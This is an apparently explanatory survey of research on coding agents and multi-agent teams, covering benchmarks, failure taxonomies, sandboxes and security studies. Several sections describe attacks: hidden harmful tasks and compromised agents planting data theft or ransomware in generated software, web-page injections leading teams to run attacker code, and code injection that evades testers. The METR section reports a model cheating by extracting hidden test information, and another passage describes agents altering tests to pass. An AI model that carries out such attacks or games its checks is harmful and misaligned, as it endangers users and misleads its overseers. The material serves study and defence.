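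### AgentForge takes the team apart

In *AgentForge*, Kumar, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a team of language-model agents on repairing existing software, using SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problem reports from 11 Python projects. A repair counts only if it makes certain failing tests pass without breaking others. The tests come from outside the team, so the model does not grade its own work, although some of SWE-bench's tests are flawed.

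In AgentForge, a Planner divides the task into steps and a Coder writes the patch. A Tester writes tests, which AgentForge runs in a container without network access. If any fail, a Debugger gets up to three attempts to fix the failures. A Critic then gives the final verdict. All five agents used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

AgentForge solved 40.0% of the tasks. A single call to GPT-4o, with no tools or second attempt, solved 14.0%. A single agent that could read files, write code and run tests for up to ten steps solved 12.0%. This agent oddly did worse than the model without tools, which suggests that the baseline was weak. The researchers also quote 18.1% for SWE-agent, a better-known single agent, but that figure came from an earlier study with a different model configuration.

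To find out which parts of the team mattered, Kumar and colleagues removed one agent at a time and repeated the first 100 tasks:

| Configuration | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full team | 42 |
| Without the Critic | 38 |
| Without the Debugger | 31 |
| Without the Tester | 28 |
| Without the Planner | 19 |
| Single call to the model | 14 |

Removing the Tester or the Debugger breaks the feedback loop. AgentForge solved 14 fewer tasks without the Tester and 11 fewer without the Debugger. The AgentForge paper calls this loop the main source of the system's performance, but removing the Planner led to a larger drop of 23 tasks. The Planner decides which agent handles each step, so without it the team shrinks to one unstructured coding step. That experiment therefore can't separate the value of planning from that of the other agents. The system solved four fewer tasks without the Critic,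 a difference that could easily be chance.

Kumar and colleagues also give a simple condition for when dividing the work helps. If agent *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, and a single agent doing the whole job fails with probability *p*, the team does better when

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) > 1 − p

Five agents that each fail 5% of the time all succeed about 77% of the time. The team is therefore more reliable than a single agent that fails 30% of the time, but less reliable than one that fails 20% of the time. When failure rates are small, the team does better only if its agents' rates add up to less than the single agent's, so dividing the work must make each job much easier. This calculation assumes independent failures and leaves out repairs. A Debugger can raise the success rate above this estimate, and agents that share a misunderstanding can all fail to catch it.

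The full team cost about 2.7 times as much as the single call, so AgentForge's lead reflects the extra computation as well as the team and the feedback. Some of the paper's details are also inconsistent, such as a 34% share of eight failures. The ablations are good evidence that this particular team needs its feedback loop, but weaker evidence that the loop requires several agents, because a single agent can also write tests, run them and repair its code.

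### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted that teams of agents often did little better than single agents on popular benchmarks. They examined records from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, to study their failures. ChatDev got only a third of the programs right in the study's own programming test. In ChatDev's original evaluation, 88% of programs ran, but that figure counts programs that ran whether or not they were correct, and the tasks were different.

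Six human experts helped to develop a taxonomy with 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its task or role, repeats a step, or loses the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent fails to ask for clarification, withholds information, or ignores another agent's input |
| Task verification | The team stops too early, or a checker approves a wrong result |

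To test whether the definitions were clear, the researchers measured how well the experts agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here *pₒ* is the observed share of matching labels and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. The experts' kappa was 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the much larger collection of 1,642 records. Its accuracy against the experts' labels was 94%, and its kappa was 0.77. If accuracy means the share of matching labels, these figures imply that chance would have produced about 74% agreement, probably because most kinds of failure are absent from most records. The 94% therefore makes the model's labelling look more reliable than it is, although a kappa of 0.77 is still fairly good.

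Later research supports the broad categories more than the finest distinctions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built a separate taxonomy from 3,211 failed runs. A sample of 50 contained all the broad categories, but some rare failures, such as sycophantic agreement between agents, took far larger samples to find. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed, and that faulty runs often finished without an error signal, a serious problem for a headless system that relies on exit codes.

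Cemri and colleagues argued that better models would not be enough to solve these problems, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly organised group (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). That is plausible for missing information and unclear stopping rules. But a better model should misread fewer requests and write better tests, so the failure rates from 2025 probably don't apply to current systems. The failure categories are still useful. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied them to agents that could consult a stronger model and found that verification failures were still common on SWE-bench. When an outside rule decided when to consult the stronger model, the agents often ignored its advice.

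*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links each category to a place where a designer can add a check: the task and role descriptions, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for finishing. For the drawing program, checking the task description would have taken the least work, because it could have caught the mistake before any agent wrote code.

### One agent or several at the same cost

Teams usually use more computation than the single agents in these comparisons, which can improve results by itself. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controlled for this by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model produces while working out an answer. It tested three families of models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The single agent consistently matched or beat the teams, unless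 its ability to use the material in its context had degraded enough.

These questions didn't involve writing or running code, so the result may not carry over to programming. The exception could matter more there, because a long coding run fills the context with old error messages and abandoned attempts. A team can avoid this by giving each agent only what it needs, as ChatDev does between phases. A harness can do something similar for a single agent by summarising its history, but this may lose instructions.

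Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, compared energy use, running time and accuracy on software tasks. Their baseline was a single query to a model, with no agent. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on writing code, spotting poor code that would need later work, finding security vulnerabilities and two jobs involving log files. On average, teams used 6.36 times as much energy as the single query and took 6.07 times as long. The single query had the highest average accuracy on four of the five tasks.

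The researchers then looked for *Pareto-optimal* set-ups, meaning that no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on another. Of the 66 they found, 36 were single queries, 23 were single agents and only one was a full team. This count favours low-energy set-ups, which can qualify even if they are less accurate. But the accuracy results also give little reason to use a team for most of these tasks.

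Teams did have the highest average accuracy at finding vulnerabilities. In their work on AutoGen, Wu and colleagues had also found that a separate agent was better at spotting unsafe code. A second agent may be most useful for finding faults in existing code. Neither result shows whether teams are better at writing whole programs.

A fair test would give a single agent the same model, executor, outside tests and token budget as a team. It would also run each task many times, because token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task, according to measurements cited in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). Ordinary benchmark scores can't replace such a test because, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out, they mix the effects of an agent system's design with those of the model, the prompts and the spending limits.

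Until someone runs that test, developers have better evidence that running and repairing code helps than that dividing the work among job titles does. A team can still be useful when speed matters more than token use, because several agents can work on separate parts of a large program at once, as they did to write a C compiler.

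## Malicious users and compromised agents: an experiment on three frameworks

The fault in the last section's colour meter was accidental, but people can also plant faults in a team's software on purpose. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this on ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse. In one, a malicious user gives uncompromised agents a request with a harmful task hidden in it. In the other, the user is honest but some of the agents are compromised, which could happen if a team includes agents from outside suppliers. Either attack could produce, for example, a body-mass calculator that works properly but also records everything its owner types.

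### The 480 cases

The researchers took 40 ordinary software requests from ChatDev's collection, one from each category, and combined each with 12 harmful behaviours, for 480 cases in total. The behaviours included stealing data, spying on the user, forcing advertisements onto the screen, locking files for ransom and copying harmful code into other files.

The researchers added the hidden task to the request to simulate a malicious user, and to the agents' standing instructions to simulate compromised agents. They compromised the design, coding and testing agents separately and in every combination, and their main results are for the most damaging combination in each framework.

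All the agents in the main runs used GPT-4o-mini. A larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether the finished software could carry out the harmful behaviour. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which it could.

The defence was a set of extra instructions telling the agents not to access sensitive data without permission, insert harmful code or make software that copies itself. These went into the agents' standing instructions when the user was malicious, and into the honest user's request when the agents were compromised.

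| Situation | Framework | Attack success | Reduction with defence | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | ChatDev | 93% | 73 points | 20% |
| | MetaGPT | 45% | 40 points | 5% |
| | AgentVerse | 71% | 49 points | 22% |
| Compromised agents | ChatDev | 71% | 45 points | 26% |
| | MetaGPT | 84% | 7 points | 77% |
| | AgentVerse | 45% | 42 points | 3% |

Wang and colleagues give the reductions as percentages, almost certainly meaning percentage points rather than shares of the original rate. When ChatDev faced a malicious user without the defence, it refused or produced harmless software in 1.7% of cases, and the defence increased this "by 72%". A relative increase of 72% would raise the rate only to 2.9%, far too little to explain the fall in successful attacks. An increase of 72 points would raise it to about 74%, which, together with the 20% of attacks that still succeed, accounts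 for nearly all the cases. The last column of the table therefore comes from subtraction.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence works better against malicious users than against compromised agents. This holds for ChatDev and especially for MetaGPT, but in AgentVerse, 22% of attacks with a malicious user still succeeded against the defence, compared with 3% of attacks with compromised agents.

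The figures for malicious users are also somewhat favourable to the defence, because they come from the best of seven ways of choosing which agents to protect. The study did not measure how often the protected teams refused honest requests. The attacker used the same hidden tasks with and without the defence, whereas a real attacker could look for wording that gets around it.

### How far the user's request travels

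Wang and colleagues attribute MetaGPT's resistance to malicious users to how it passes on a request. ChatDev and AgentVerse share the request with the whole team, but MetaGPT gives it only to its first agent, which rewrites it as a requirements document. The rewriting might leave out a hidden task. If so, the same step that can lose an honest user's request for a drawing program also protects against malicious users.

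They attribute the results for compromised agents to how much control a single agent has. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, work passes from one phase to the next, so a compromised agent can control a whole phase. In AgentVerse, the agents discuss the work as a group over several rounds, which gives the others a chance to object.

Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on a comparison of three frameworks that differ in many other ways. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, warns that a single design change often alters who talks to whom, what the agents share and which permissions they hold. A better test would make MetaGPT send the request to every agent, change nothing else, and run the 480 cases again.

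Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, ran a more controlled experiment. They gave 160 harmful coding requests to GPT-4o, first as a single agent and then as teams with different communication patterns. The single agent completed 9.4% of the harmful tasks. Four specialists under an orchestrator completed 17.5%, and four that could all communicate with one another completed 20.6%. Four in a chain, each receiving the previous agent's output, completed 42.5%.

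This seems to contradict the explanation for MetaGPT, which also passes work down a chain. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request looks like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents, so they don't refuse it. Differences in the requests may explain this. In the *Shadows* cases, the harmful part was added to a harmless task, so an agent could lose it and still deliver a calculator. In the coding tests, the task itself was harmful. A chain might therefore remove a hidden harmful addition while making an openly harmful task look ordinary.

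The safest pattern also depended on the kind of work. On browser tasks, the orchestrated specialists completed 31% of the harmful tasks, the most of any team. The single agent completed 10%, and the agents that could all talk to one another completed only 7%. A developer therefore can't choose a safe pattern from a general rule and would have to test it on the team's actual work.

### Which agents matter most

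Wang and colleagues also compared the phases of development. The most damaging phase to compromise was not always the most useful one to protect against a malicious user:

| Framework | Most damaging single phase to compromise | Most useful single phase to protect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | Testing | Testing |
| MetaGPT | Coding | Design |
| AgentVerse | Coding | Coding |

Compromising only the design agents had almost no effect in ChatDev and was the least effective single-phase attack in MetaGPT. The later agents have more direct control over the finished program. In ChatDev, the programmer also works in the testing phase, so a compromised programmer can change the code after the other agents have finished. The design agents matter most for MetaGPT's defence, however, because one of them receives the user's request.

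Protecting only the most important agents worked nearly as well as protecting all of them. Compromising every agent was never the most effective attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents hesitate when they have to pursue the honest task and the harmful one at once, and that harmful material from earlier phases can trigger the model's safety training.

An earlier experiment found that faults in the early phases can be serious too. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time produce subtle errors across six systems and four kinds of task. In MetaGPT, a faulty Product Manager lowered the score on programming problems to 22.0%, compared with 26.8% for a faulty Engineer. The difference is about eight of the 164 problems and could be due to chance. Still, a wrong requirement might do more damage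 than a hidden harmful task added at the same point, because the other agents spread a wrong requirement simply by doing their jobs, whereas the hidden task only works if they build something the user never requested.

Huang and colleagues also compared team structures. A faulty agent lowered the average score by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in teams whose members all talk to one another, and 23.7 in chains. They classed AgentVerse as hierarchical and MetaGPT as a chain, which fits AgentVerse's better resistance to compromised agents. But they tested only two systems for each structure, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of three frameworks. Scores fell most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation.

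As a remedy, the researchers told every agent to challenge the others' work and added an inspector that reads and corrects all messages. In one three-agent coding team, a faulty coder reduced the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. This was the best result in the study, and the faults were ordinary bugs.

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, inserted a data-stealing function into a coding agent's output and checked whether it was still there at the end. With GPT-4.1-mini as coder and tester, it survived in 92% to 100% of cases, because a tester checks whether the program does its job and an extra function doesn't interfere with that. Adding a reviewer reduced survival to between 1.4% and 6.7%, even though the reviewer's instructions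 mentioned only correctness. With two small open-weight models, survival stayed at roughly 95%, so the benefit depended on the model. They then tried a dedicated security agent, which caught every attack at first, but misleading text inside the code raised the attack success rate to 72%. Reviewers therefore need protection too, because they read material that an attacker may have written.

### The judge and the choice of model

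The success rates in *Shadows in the Code* depend on GPT-4o's judgement. To check it, people assessed 407 programs, and their verdicts matched GPT-4o's 86.34% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 76% for redirecting users to advertising sites to 97% for displaying advertisements. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, reports a similar result for another set of malicious-code responses. GPT-4o agreed with experts on those about 80% of the time, or 90% when the researchers merged four grades into two.

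But the 407 programs all came from ChatDev running on GPT-3.5, because GPT-4o-mini produced too few failed attacks to test the judge properly. If the same error rate applied everywhere, and every error went in the worst direction, each success rate could be wrong by about 14 points and the gap between two rates by about 27. The 48-point gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT with a malicious user would remain, though smaller, but the 22-point gap between ChatDev and AgentVerse might disappear.

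Wang and colleagues also ran ChatDev with 13 models against a malicious user, and concluded that more advanced models are mostly more vulnerable. A selection of their results suggests a simpler explanation:

| Model | Attack succeeded | Refused or harmless | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
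| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

The last column is the remainder after the other two and presumably counts runs that produced no working program. Llama 3.1 8B looks safest in the second column, but it rarely refused, and almost half its runs produced neither result. Excluding the "neither" cases, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 91% with Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the better models' apparent vulnerability probably comes from their ability to write working software.

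### Trust between agents

A team can also do harm when its user and all its agents are honest. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) had honest users ask teams to read a web page that an attacker controlled. They tested the frameworks CrewAI, MetaGPT (using its data-analysis agent) and AutoGen (with three kinds of orchestrator). They counted an attack as successful if the team tried to run the attacker's program, which they stopped just before it started.

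Average success rates ranged from 45% to 64%, depending on the orchestrator. Older prompt-injection attacks almost never worked on the same systems. GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user asked for it directly, but teams running on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of these attacks. The model mattered at least as much as the framework: MetaGPT's rate was 90% with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The averages are approximate because they don't match the rates for individual models. For example, one AutoGen set-up has a reported average of 58%, but the rates for its four models average 76.5%.

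Triedman and colleagues attribute the problem to trust between agents. One agent reads the page and reports to the orchestrator, which then treats text from an unknown source as if it were the agent's own report. A refusal by one agent may not stop the others. In one run, the coding agent refused to write harmful code, so the file-reading agent wrote some instead, and the executor ran it. In another, the agents finished describing a harmless file, then explored the folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

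*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) compared sources of harmful instructions across 18 models. Of these, 17 (94.4%) obeyed a direct malicious prompt, 15 (83.3%) obeyed instructions in a retrieved document, and all 18 obeyed another agent. The differences between sources therefore come from only a few models.

The attacks on web-reading teams and the attacks in *Shadows in the Code* need different protection. A sandbox limits the damage when a team runs an attacker's program during its work, but harmful code in the finished software takes effect later, on someone else's computer. The recipient could run the new program in a separate sandbox with no network access and some dummy files. This test would reveal harmful code in a body-mass calculator if the program tried to open a connection or encrypt those files, but it would miss code that acts only after the test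 is over.

### Tests on 2026 models

Wang and colleagues published the conference version of their study in March 2026, but all 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. The other attack rates above also come from older models. Hagag and colleagues repeated their coding tests with the much newer GPT-5.4, which completed none of the harmful tasks in any team layout. It completed at most 3% of the browser tasks. These are large improvements, but the tests covered only malicious users, not compromised agents.

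Current models do less well when no single step looks harmful. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) reports tests of three Gemini Flash models (3.5, 3.7 and 3.8) on attacks that combine individually harmless tool operations. Without added protection, the agents completed 72.9% to 84.5% of the attacks. Five scanners that examine one tool at a time detected none of them. The tests used coding agents rather than role-playing teams, but dividing a job among specialists also gives each agent a part that looks harmless.

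*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) applies the same idea to software teams. A malicious colleague writes routine-looking work tickets, a coding agent implements them one by one, and a reviewing agent has to notice that the combined result is unsafe. The hidden tasks in *Shadows in the Code* were easier to recognise than this kind of attack because the attacker stated them outright, but they were harder to recognise than the openly harmful requests that GPT-5.4 refused.

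## OpenHands and SWE-agent: a sandbox to work in and tests to satisfy

SWE-agent and OpenHands, two open-source systems from 2024, usually give the whole job to one agent, unlike the teams in the last two sections, which divide it among agents with different roles. The agent works in a container that already holds the project's files and the software needed to run them. It continues until it submits a patch or runs out of budget. On benchmarks, tests then determine whether the patch counts as a repair. The designer has to decide in advance what the container prevents the agent from accessing and what the tests check.

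### Commands made for a model

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, found that the language models of the time used an ordinary command shell badly. Changing a few lines in the middle of a file took an awkward command, and the shell printed nothing to confirm the change. Printing a long file to find one function filled the context with text the model didn't need. The researchers therefore wrote a small set of commands for models, which they called an *agent-computer interface*:

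| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| `find_file`, `search_file`, `search_dir` | Find a file by name, or find text in a file or folder. If there are more than 50 matches, the agent has to search again with a narrower term |
| `open`, `goto`, `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` | Show 100 numbered lines of a file at a time |
| `edit` | Replace a range of lines and show the result |
| `create` | Make a new file |
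| `submit` | Turn all the edits into a patch and end the run |

The agent can still use ordinary shell commands, for example to run tests.

After each use of the `edit` command on a Python file, the harness checks for syntax errors, bad indentation and undefined names. If the edit has introduced an error, the harness undoes the edit and returns the error, the original lines and the lines as edited. This check can block legitimate edits. For example, to remove a parameter from a function, an agent has to remove every use of it first or in the same edit, because otherwise the check finds an undefined name.

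More than half of the runs (51.7%) had at least one rejected edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one rejection. Errors in these runs therefore came in clusters, unlike the independent errors assumed in the first section's calculation of risk over 1,000 commands.

To measure what each part of the interface contributed, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

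| Set-up | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No check on edits | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results appear one at a time | 12.0% |
| Ordinary shell only | 11.0% |
| No `edit` command | 10.3% |

A difference of three percentage points is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Most surprisingly, the agent did worse with a search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many editors for people do, than with no search commands at all. It tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or fill its context.

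On the full benchmark of 2,294 tasks, SWE-agent solved 12.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system. These scores and much of the interface are now outdated. The same developers' newer mini-swe-agent, described in the first section, gives the model only a shell, because later models need less help using it.

### One repair, from report to patch

The SWE-agent paper shows a complete run of the agent on a bug in pylint, a program that checks Python code for problems. Pylint warns about comments that programmers have marked as reminders with tags such as TODO, and users can choose their own tags. Someone reported that pylint ignored any tag made entirely of punctuation. With the tags `YES` and `???`, it gave a warning for `# YES: yes` but not for `# ???: no`.

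The agent began by reproducing the fault. It created a file with those two comments, ran pylint on it and got only the first warning. It then searched the project for `--notes`, the name of the option that sets the tags, but the search program treated the dashes as part of one of its own options and returned an error. The agent repeated the search unchanged and got the same error. It then searched for `notes` and found 24 matches, nine of them in one file.

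The agent opened that file, scrolled down and found the pattern that pylint uses to recognise tags. It changed the end of the pattern and ran pylint again, and this time both warnings appeared. It then deleted its test file and submitted the patch. The run took 13 commands.

With the two tags filled in, these are the original pattern, the agent's version and the version that pylint's developers had written:

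```
original:    #\s*(YES|\?\?\?)\b
agent:       #\s*(YES|\?\?\?)(?=\W|$)
developers:  #\s*(YES|\?\?\?)(?=(:|\s|\Z))
```

In the original, `\b` requires a boundary between a word character (a letter, digit or underscore) and something else. `???:` has no such boundary, because the question mark and the colon are both punctuation. The agent's pattern accepts a tag followed by any non-word character or by the end of the comment. The developers' pattern requires a colon, a space or the end of the comment after the tag.

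The agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests. Yang and colleagues warned that it might still have side effects that the tests miss, and applying the three patterns to a few comments confirms that the two repairs behave differently:

| Comment | Original | Agent | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `# ???: no` | No warning | Warning | Warning |
| `# ????` | No warning | Warning | No warning |
| `# YES-man` | Warning | Warning | No warning |

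The developers' version isn't obviously better than the agent's. It changes how pylint handles `# YES-man`, which nobody had complained about, while the agent's version adds a warning for four question marks. It's unclear from the problem report or the tests, which both patches pass, how pylint should handle either case.

### The record and the container in OpenHands

*OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader platform whose agents can also browse the web and analyse data. Its default agent writes its actions as code, the format that did well in the 17-model experiment described in the first section.

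OpenHands records each run as an *event stream*, a chronological list of every action, *observation* (the result of an action) and user message. The harness builds each prompt from this list. Because nobody watches a headless run, the list is also the main evidence of what the agent did.

OpenHands starts a Docker container for each session, with a small server inside. The server receives actions, passes them to a command shell, a Python session or a web browser, and returns the observations. The part of the harness that calls the model runs outside the container. OpenHands can add this server to any container image, which is a saved copy of an operating system and its software, so the agent can work in the same environment as the project's developers.

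Users normally work with OpenHands through a chat window, where they can watch the agent's actions and interrupt. In headless mode, they start a task from the command line without the chat window. The default agent can still send a message instead of running code, for instance to ask what the user meant, so the harness has to send a standard reply or end the run.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenHands solved 26% of SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $1.10 per task. That score is also out of date, and the software has since changed. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), the agent, the web server, several command-line programs and the code for different kinds of container were all in one codebase. Much of its structure dated from the project's first weeks, so the developers redesigned it. The event log and the sandboxed workspace remain central.

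### What the container leaves open

The agent needs files to work on, so OpenHands gives the container access to a folder the user chooses. As in AutoGen, the agent can damage or delete anything in that folder. Working on a copy protects the original files, but someone still has to check the patch before running it outside the container.

Network access is easy to overlook. In another run in the SWE-agent paper, the agent repaired `requests`, a Python library for contacting websites, and tested its work by sending a request to a public site. The site replied, so code in that container could reach the internet. This request was harmless, but code could use the same connection to send out the project's files. Limiting the container to a list of permitted addresses reduces this risk, although isolation can fail, as it did in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

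A container also provides little protection for any credentials inside it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on shared clusters of computers that keeps the cluster's access token out of the sandbox and runs the code without administrator rights. Every session gets a new sandbox, because a reused one can carry data or damage from one user to the next. The design also calls for stronger isolation than ordinary containers for agents that run generated code, because ordinary containers share the host's kernel.

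These measures protect only people who use them. *SideKernel* (2026) reports anecdotal evidence that most users of coding agents run no sandbox at all.

### A source-code audit of one agent's harness

In the OpenHands design, much of the harness runs outside the container. It interprets the model's output, picks a tool, fills in the file path and checks the permission rules. If it checks permission only after acting, or fills in a path that leads outside the sandbox, even a secure container offers no protection.

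In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited this layer in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. Between 31 January and 15 May 2026, the OpenClaw project published 602 security advisories (public notices of vulnerabilities), almost six a day. The researchers recovered suitable source code for 446 of them, including 12 that the project rated critical and 134 that it rated high.

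The weaknesses fall into five areas: building prompts, running tools, confining those tools, using the network and checking who may give instructions. The most common weakness, reported in 77 advisories, let someone bypass an authorisation check. In 31 advisories, a file path could lead outside its intended folder, and in 30, text from outside could run as a command. These are familiar software bugs, but they are more dangerous in an agent's harness because it already has access to the user's shell and passwords.

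The researchers then wrote rules for finding such bugs with Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that scan source code without running it. They based the rules on 229 advisories from before 1 April and tested them once on 217 later ones:

| Scanner | Found with standard rules | Found after adding the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The test was generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the later fix changed, even if the warning had nothing to do with the vulnerability. On the current version of OpenClaw, the new rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. A reviewer checked 50 of these, and only six matched the weakness that the rule describes. The rules could help someone find places to inspect, but a developer who relied on them alone would have to sort through thousands of false alarms.

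The audit is good evidence that a harness can be a serious weak point. It can't show whether OpenClaw is worse than other agents, because the researchers didn't examine any others, and a project publishes more advisories when more people look for faults.

### When the agent decides that it has finished

SWE-bench grades each patch with tests that the agent doesn't see during the run, including new tests from the people who fixed the original problem. The agent therefore has to decide when to submit, and the 2024 models did this poorly.

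SWE-agent had a budget of $4 per task, after which the harness submitted whatever edits existed. The agent submitted before reaching that limit on 69% of tasks. These early submissions included 93% of its successes, and it solved 12.47% of the tasks overall. The share of early submissions that were correct was therefore about

0.93 × 12.47 / 69 ≈ 17%

So when the agent decided on its own that the work was done, it was wrong about five times in six. A newer model should do much better, but a headless loop that lets the model decide when to stop still relies on the same kind of judgement.

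The agent's own tests provide stronger evidence when it runs them before the edit as well as after. In the pylint run, the agent saw the fault before the edit and saw it disappear afterwards. In the `requests` run, it wrote its test script only after changing the code. The script ran without an error, but the agent hadn't checked whether it would fail on the original code. A harness can enforce the better practice by requiring each new test to fail on the original code first.

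Even a test that someone else wrote becomes weaker when a loop can keep trying. Suppose that a task is too hard for the agent, and each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing the tests anyway. If the loop allows ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one wrong patch passes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Real attempts aren't independent, because each one builds on the last. But the test feedback could also raise the chance of a false pass, since the agent learns what the tests check and can write code that handles only those cases. In the first section's example, the repaired `parse_price` passed every test but still misread German prices.

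### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests, which could reject correct solutions. This rate doesn't apply to the whole set because the 138 problems weren't a random sample, but it amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a model could pass by remembering the answer.

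A correct solution can fail a test taken from one particular fix, because the test may require details that nobody could work out from the problem report. In the pylint repair, the agent's patch would have failed a test that `# ????` produces no warning if the benchmark had included one, although the report never mentions four question marks.

In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If no honest solution can pass a broken task, an agent that works honestly can score at most about 70%. A higher score would be a reason to suspect that the agent remembered answers or cheated.

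In a headless loop, a flawed test can distort the score and also misdirect the agent. If the agent submits a correct repair and the test fails, the harness returns the task for another attempt. The agent can then damage the repair to satisfy the test, change the test, or keep trying until it reaches its limit. A person would probably notice after a few rounds that the test was wrong. A headless harness needs a way for the agent to report a flawed test and stop, and the system that started the run has to treat that report differently from an ordinary failure.

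### METR's three figures for one model

An agent may also pass a test by exploiting the test itself. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

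METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

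| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The way cheating is scored can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four attempts are left out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The tasks would then be longer than the model's time horizon, equal to it, or shorter than it, respectively.

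METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the length of the tasks, and leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate METR saw may not hold in another harness.

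OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, which limits its independence. METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

A headless loop that accepts any passing result uses the scoring rule that gave METR's highest figure. METR could calculate its lowest only because it had detected the cheating. Most developers who leave an agent running overnight don't examine its run that closely, and the agent can often cheat more easily than in the ways METR described, by editing the project's tests.

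### Checks outside the agent's reach

The simplest protection is to separate the tests the agent works with from the tests used to judge its work. The harness can copy the finished patch into a new container, restore the original test files and run them there. Changes the agent made to the tests, or to the software in its own container, then do not affect the result.

Hidden tests catch more wrong patches if the agent gets no feedback from them. In the earlier calculation, a wrong patch passed the visible tests at some point in 65% of runs. If that patch also has an independent 10% chance of passing the hidden tests, and the harness runs them only once, false successes fall to 6.5% of runs. If the harness returns the result and allows another attempt, this advantage shrinks with each attempt. The intermediate submissions in METR's evaluation are an extreme case, because the model used them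 to learn about the tests directly.

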